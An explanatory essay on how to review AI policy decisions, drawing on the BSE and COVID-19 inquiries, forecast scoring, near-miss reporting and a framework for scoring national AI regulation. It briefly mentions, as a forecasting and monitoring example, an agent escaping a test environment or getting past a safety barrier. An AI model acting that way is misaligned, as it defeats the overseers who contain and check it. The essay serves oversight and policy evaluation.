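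Suppose AISI warns that criminals could use a new model to break into hospital networks. Ministers tell hospitals to install urgent security fixes, and no attack follows. The advice may still have been wrong, because the model was never good enough. Ministers may have ordered the fixes before they read the warning. Or the fixes may have been useless, and criminals preferred to attack banks. Reviewers who know only that no attack happened can't tell what to change, because each problem has a different remedy. Bad advice calls for better testing, unread advice for a quicker route to ministers, and a useless policy for repeal.

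### Why a good outcome proves little

In the second half of 2021, Britain's four governments relied on vaccines to control COVID-19. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says this could have been disastrous if the vaccines had been less effective or the Omicron variant as severe as earlier ones. The governments were partly lucky. In 1976, by contrast, American officials had good reason to make a swine flu vaccine, although the pandemic they feared never came.

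Luck is especially hard to detect when disasters are rare. Suppose a testing rule, if it works, cuts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 90% if the rule works and 82% if it is useless. A minister who began with a 50% belief in the rule should raise it after ten quiet years to

0.904 ÷ (0.904 + 0.817) = 53%

The minister can learn almost nothing about whether the rule worked from ten years without a catastrophe. A catastrophe in that time would be stronger evidence, but there would still be a 34% chance that the rule had worked. Reviewers therefore have to judge the decision by the reasons behind it, and the policy by events that happen more often than catastrophes.

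### A review that starts before the decision

The review begins on the day of the decision, when officials write down the options, the evidence, the forecasts with their dates and probabilities, and who disagreed. They need a written record because people can misremember their own forecasts. In a study published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of possible outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students were later asked to recall their estimates, most remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

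Officials can then score the forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = Σ (p − o)² ÷ N

Here p is the forecast probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of forecasts. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Take two panels that made four forecasts each:

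| Event within a year | Panel A | Panel B | Happened? | A's squared error | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes a set hacking test | 90% | 60% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Criminals use AI to close a hospital ward | 70% | 60% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| A company cancels a release after a test | 20% | 40% | No | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| An agent escapes a test environment | 60% | 40% | No | 0.36 | 0.16 |
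| Brier score | | | | 0.125 | 0.16 |

Panel A did better despite one bad miss. But if no ward had closed, B would have done better, scoring 0.21 to A's 0.225, so four forecasts are far too few to tell which panel to trust.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, barely separates good forecasts of rare catastrophes from bad ones. If the true yearly risk is 2%, a forecaster who correctly says 2% every year will average 0.0196 in the long run, and one who always says zero will average 0.0200, where lower is better. In any period without a catastrophe, the forecaster who always says zero gets the better score. Panels should therefore also forecast common events, such as next year's test results and the number of incidents.

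Near misses are another source of evidence. American pilots who report an unintentional mistake to NASA within ten days can normally avoid a penalty, so investigators hear about many errors that caused no crash. An AI regulator could log every case in which an agent got past one barrier before another stopped it. A fall in reports might mean that companies had become safer or that staff had stopped reporting, so inspectors would need to check a sample of company records.

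Reviewers should also look at places that chose different policies. In autumn 2020, Scotland quickly brought in strict local measures. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that cases there grew more gradually and that Scotland avoided a nationwide lockdown that season. England's weaker restrictions let the virus spread rapidly.

Such comparisons can overstate a policy's effect if it shifts harm elsewhere. Suppose two neighbouring states each have 50 AI-enabled attacks on hospitals a year. One passes a security rule, and the next year it has 40 attacks while its neighbour has 60. The rule may have prevented 20 attacks if attacks were rising everywhere, but it prevented none if criminals shifted ten attacks to the neighbouring state. To help tell which happened, reviewers could check whether the same criminal groups appear in both states.

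Someone who didn't make the decision should publish the review by a date set in advance, with the original forecasts attached. Officials who expect this may write vaguer forecasts to protect themselves, which is a reason to require a number for each one.

### The BSE Inquiry

The inquiry into BSE, the cattle disease, began in January 1998, almost two years after ministers announced that the disease was probably linked to a fatal human illness. It was meant to take a year but took more than two, and it cost £27 million, according to *The BSE Inquiry* in the London Review of Books. By the time the inquiry reported, over 80 people had died of the human illness or were thought to be dying of it, most of them young, according to its *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000).

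Ministers told the BSE Inquiry to take into account "the state of knowledge at the time", which is the right test of advice. The inquiry mainly criticised what officials did as that knowledge changed. The government didn't hide new research, but the inquiry found that it never told the public that BSE had come to seem more likely to infect people.

In 1990 a cat developed a disease similar to BSE, a sign that BSE might spread between species in a way that scrapie, the sheep disease scientists had compared it with, did not. Donald Acheson, the chief medical officer, responded by saying that beef was safe. The Telegraph quotes the inquiry's finding that he didn't explain his reason, which was that slaughterhouses were removing the parts of the cow that might be infectious. Beef was therefore safe only if slaughterhouses did this properly. The inquiry called the government's precautions sensible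 but found that officials had sometimes introduced them late and enforced them badly, partly because so many people believed there was no danger to humans. Acheson's reassurance had encouraged that belief and so weakened the precautions.

A minister could make the same mistake with AI by announcing that a model is safe when testers found only that its safeguards stopped the attacks they tried. According to the Health Foundation, the BSE inquiry recommended taking reasonable precautions even against risks that seem unlikely, and being open about them. The Lancet's *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* noted that the inquiry mostly blamed departments, committees and systems of communication, so replacing a few officials would not have solved the problem.

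### The COVID-19 Inquiry

Heather Hallett, a former judge, chairs the inquiry into Britain's handling of COVID-19. In *Core decision-making and political governance* (2025), she found that SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, gave high-quality advice under extreme pressure. Some of the advice was still wrong. The BBC reports that key advisers admitted underestimating how fast the virus was spreading.

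Ministers often commissioned advice without stating their aims clearly, and some of their questions were too detailed for the evidence to answer. John Edmunds, a disease modeller, told the UK Covid-19 inquiry that his group was slow to study lockdowns in early March 2020 because it wasn't clear that they were politically acceptable. As a result, ministers had less analysis of a policy they adopted within weeks.

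The advice was also too narrow. SAGE's organisers tended to pick experts they already knew, and one participant said that modellers from two London institutions dominated the modelling group. Economics had no equivalent group. The Treasury never estimated the overall cost of a lockdown, or of not having one, and in October 2020 Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis". Yet ministers had used some version of the phrase "following the science" at half of their 30 press conferences that spring. Hallett concluded that this obscured their responsibility for decisions.

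SAGE's minutes gave a consensus view and left out minority opinions because Deirdre Hine's review after the 2009 swine flu pandemic had recommended giving ministers one unified statement of the science. Hallett thought this had worked on balance, but wants future minutes to state the group's level of confidence and explain its uncertainties. Hine had also advised closer links between government teams and outside behavioural scientists. Fifteen years later, Hallett found the links still too weak and repeated the advice. Reviewers should therefore also check what happened to the previous review's recommendations.

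It is hard to tell how much of the advice ministers used. James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural group, said its work "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". Wales's public health agency has no full record of what it advised in the crucial early months.

The inquiry concluded that the lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have started a week earlier, which by one model's estimate would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July. False confidence inside government contributed to the delay. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports the finding that Matt Hancock, the health secretary, gave unjustified assurances about his department's ability to cope, and that its top official failed to correct them.

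The figure of 23,000 is less certain than it looks, because nobody can observe what would have happened that spring if lockdown had come earlier. Hallett explains in her own report that such models usually treat people's behaviour as constant unless the government intervenes, but in reality it changed a great deal. Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, complain that the inquiry accepted too many premises and didn't ask why advisers had left mistaken assumptions unchallenged. Heneghan has a stake in the dispute, since he was one of the dissenting scientists whom Johnson consulted in September 2020, but reviewers of any panel should ask why its advisers left mistaken assumptions unchallenged.

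### Where AI differs

The COVID-19 report came out more than five years after the first lockdown. An AI inquiry on that timetable would judge advice about models that nobody had used for years, so AI policy needs smaller reviews every few months.

Reviewers would also have worse data. Hospitals counted COVID-19 patients every day, but there is no similar measure of how close AI systems have come to causing a disaster, and companies hold most of the records. Comparisons between countries are weaker because the same few models are on sale almost everywhere. If a European rule makes a company fix a model, Americans may get the safer version as well, and a reviewer comparing the two would wrongly conclude that the rule had no effect.

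Because old AI models can be retested, reviewers can measure what the experts missed more directly than most reviewers in other fields can. A regulator could require companies to keep retired models and let it retest some of them each year with the newest methods. If the original tests had flagged five dangerous models and the new tests found three more, the original tests caught at most five-eighths of the dangerous models.

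### Scoring a policy's text

Until governments have better data on the effects of their policies, they can at least compare what the policies contain. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), published in August, provides a method for this, meant for seven countries, including Britain, China and the United States, and for the EU.

Evaluators first set a cutoff date and list every official document in force or adopted by then, so that nobody can pick only the most favorable law. They then score 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, people's rights, and social and economic benefits. A criterion scores 1 if a search finds no provision and 5 if the documents specify in detail who must do what. Evaluators must cite the text behind each score. If they can't tell whether a provision exists, perhaps because a document is unavailable,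 they mark the criterion "not scorable" instead of giving it a 1.

Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet scored any country in full, so the framework doesn't show who regulates AI best. In their one worked example, on legal force, the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get 5 because they are binding. Singapore's voluntary guidance would get 2, even though such guidance can describe good practice more clearly than a vague law.

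Countries with very different results can get the same overall score. A country with 5 for safety, 1 for rights and 3 for everything else averages 3, and so does a country with the safety and rights scores reversed. The default weights also unintentionally make a criterion count for more when its category has fewer criteria. Each category counts for 20%, but feasibility has six criteria and rights has four, so a government's ability to enforce its rules makes up 3.3% of the total, while privacy makes up 5%. Prabhakar and colleagues advise readers to start with the category scores.

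The scores measure only what a government has written down. New York City's law on hiring tools, for example, is binding but has led to few published audits. A government could also raise its score by writing a more detailed mandate for a regulator, even if that regulator never carried out an inspection. Prabhakar and colleagues accept this limit and want later studies to compare the scores with enforcement records, incident data and budgets. If countries with high scores had no fewer serious incidents than similar countries with low scores, the framework would be measuring little more than how well policies are drafted.

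### A checklist of failure signs

The signs below are reasons to ask for a record, but they don't prove failure. For example, a panel may agree because the evidence is clear, and a company may have fixed its model before the official test.

| Step | Sign of failure | Record to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | Advisers guess what ministers will accept | The written question and the government's aims |
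| Choosing experts | The panel never dissents | Each member's estimate before the discussion |
| Getting evidence | Tests never change a release | Releases that a company delayed, restricted or cancelled after a test |
| Estimating risk | Forecasts have no dates or probabilities | The forecast log, with scores |
| Deciding | Ministers say the experts left them no choice | The options they rejected, and why |
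| Involving parliament and the public | Ministers accept recommendations and nothing changes | An owner and a deadline for each one |
| Writing rules | Reviews are always postponed | The original date and the reason for each delay |
| Building a regulator | Its staff can't reproduce a company's result | Their latest attempt |
| Checking results | Every review reports success | The near-miss log, and who chose the reviewers |
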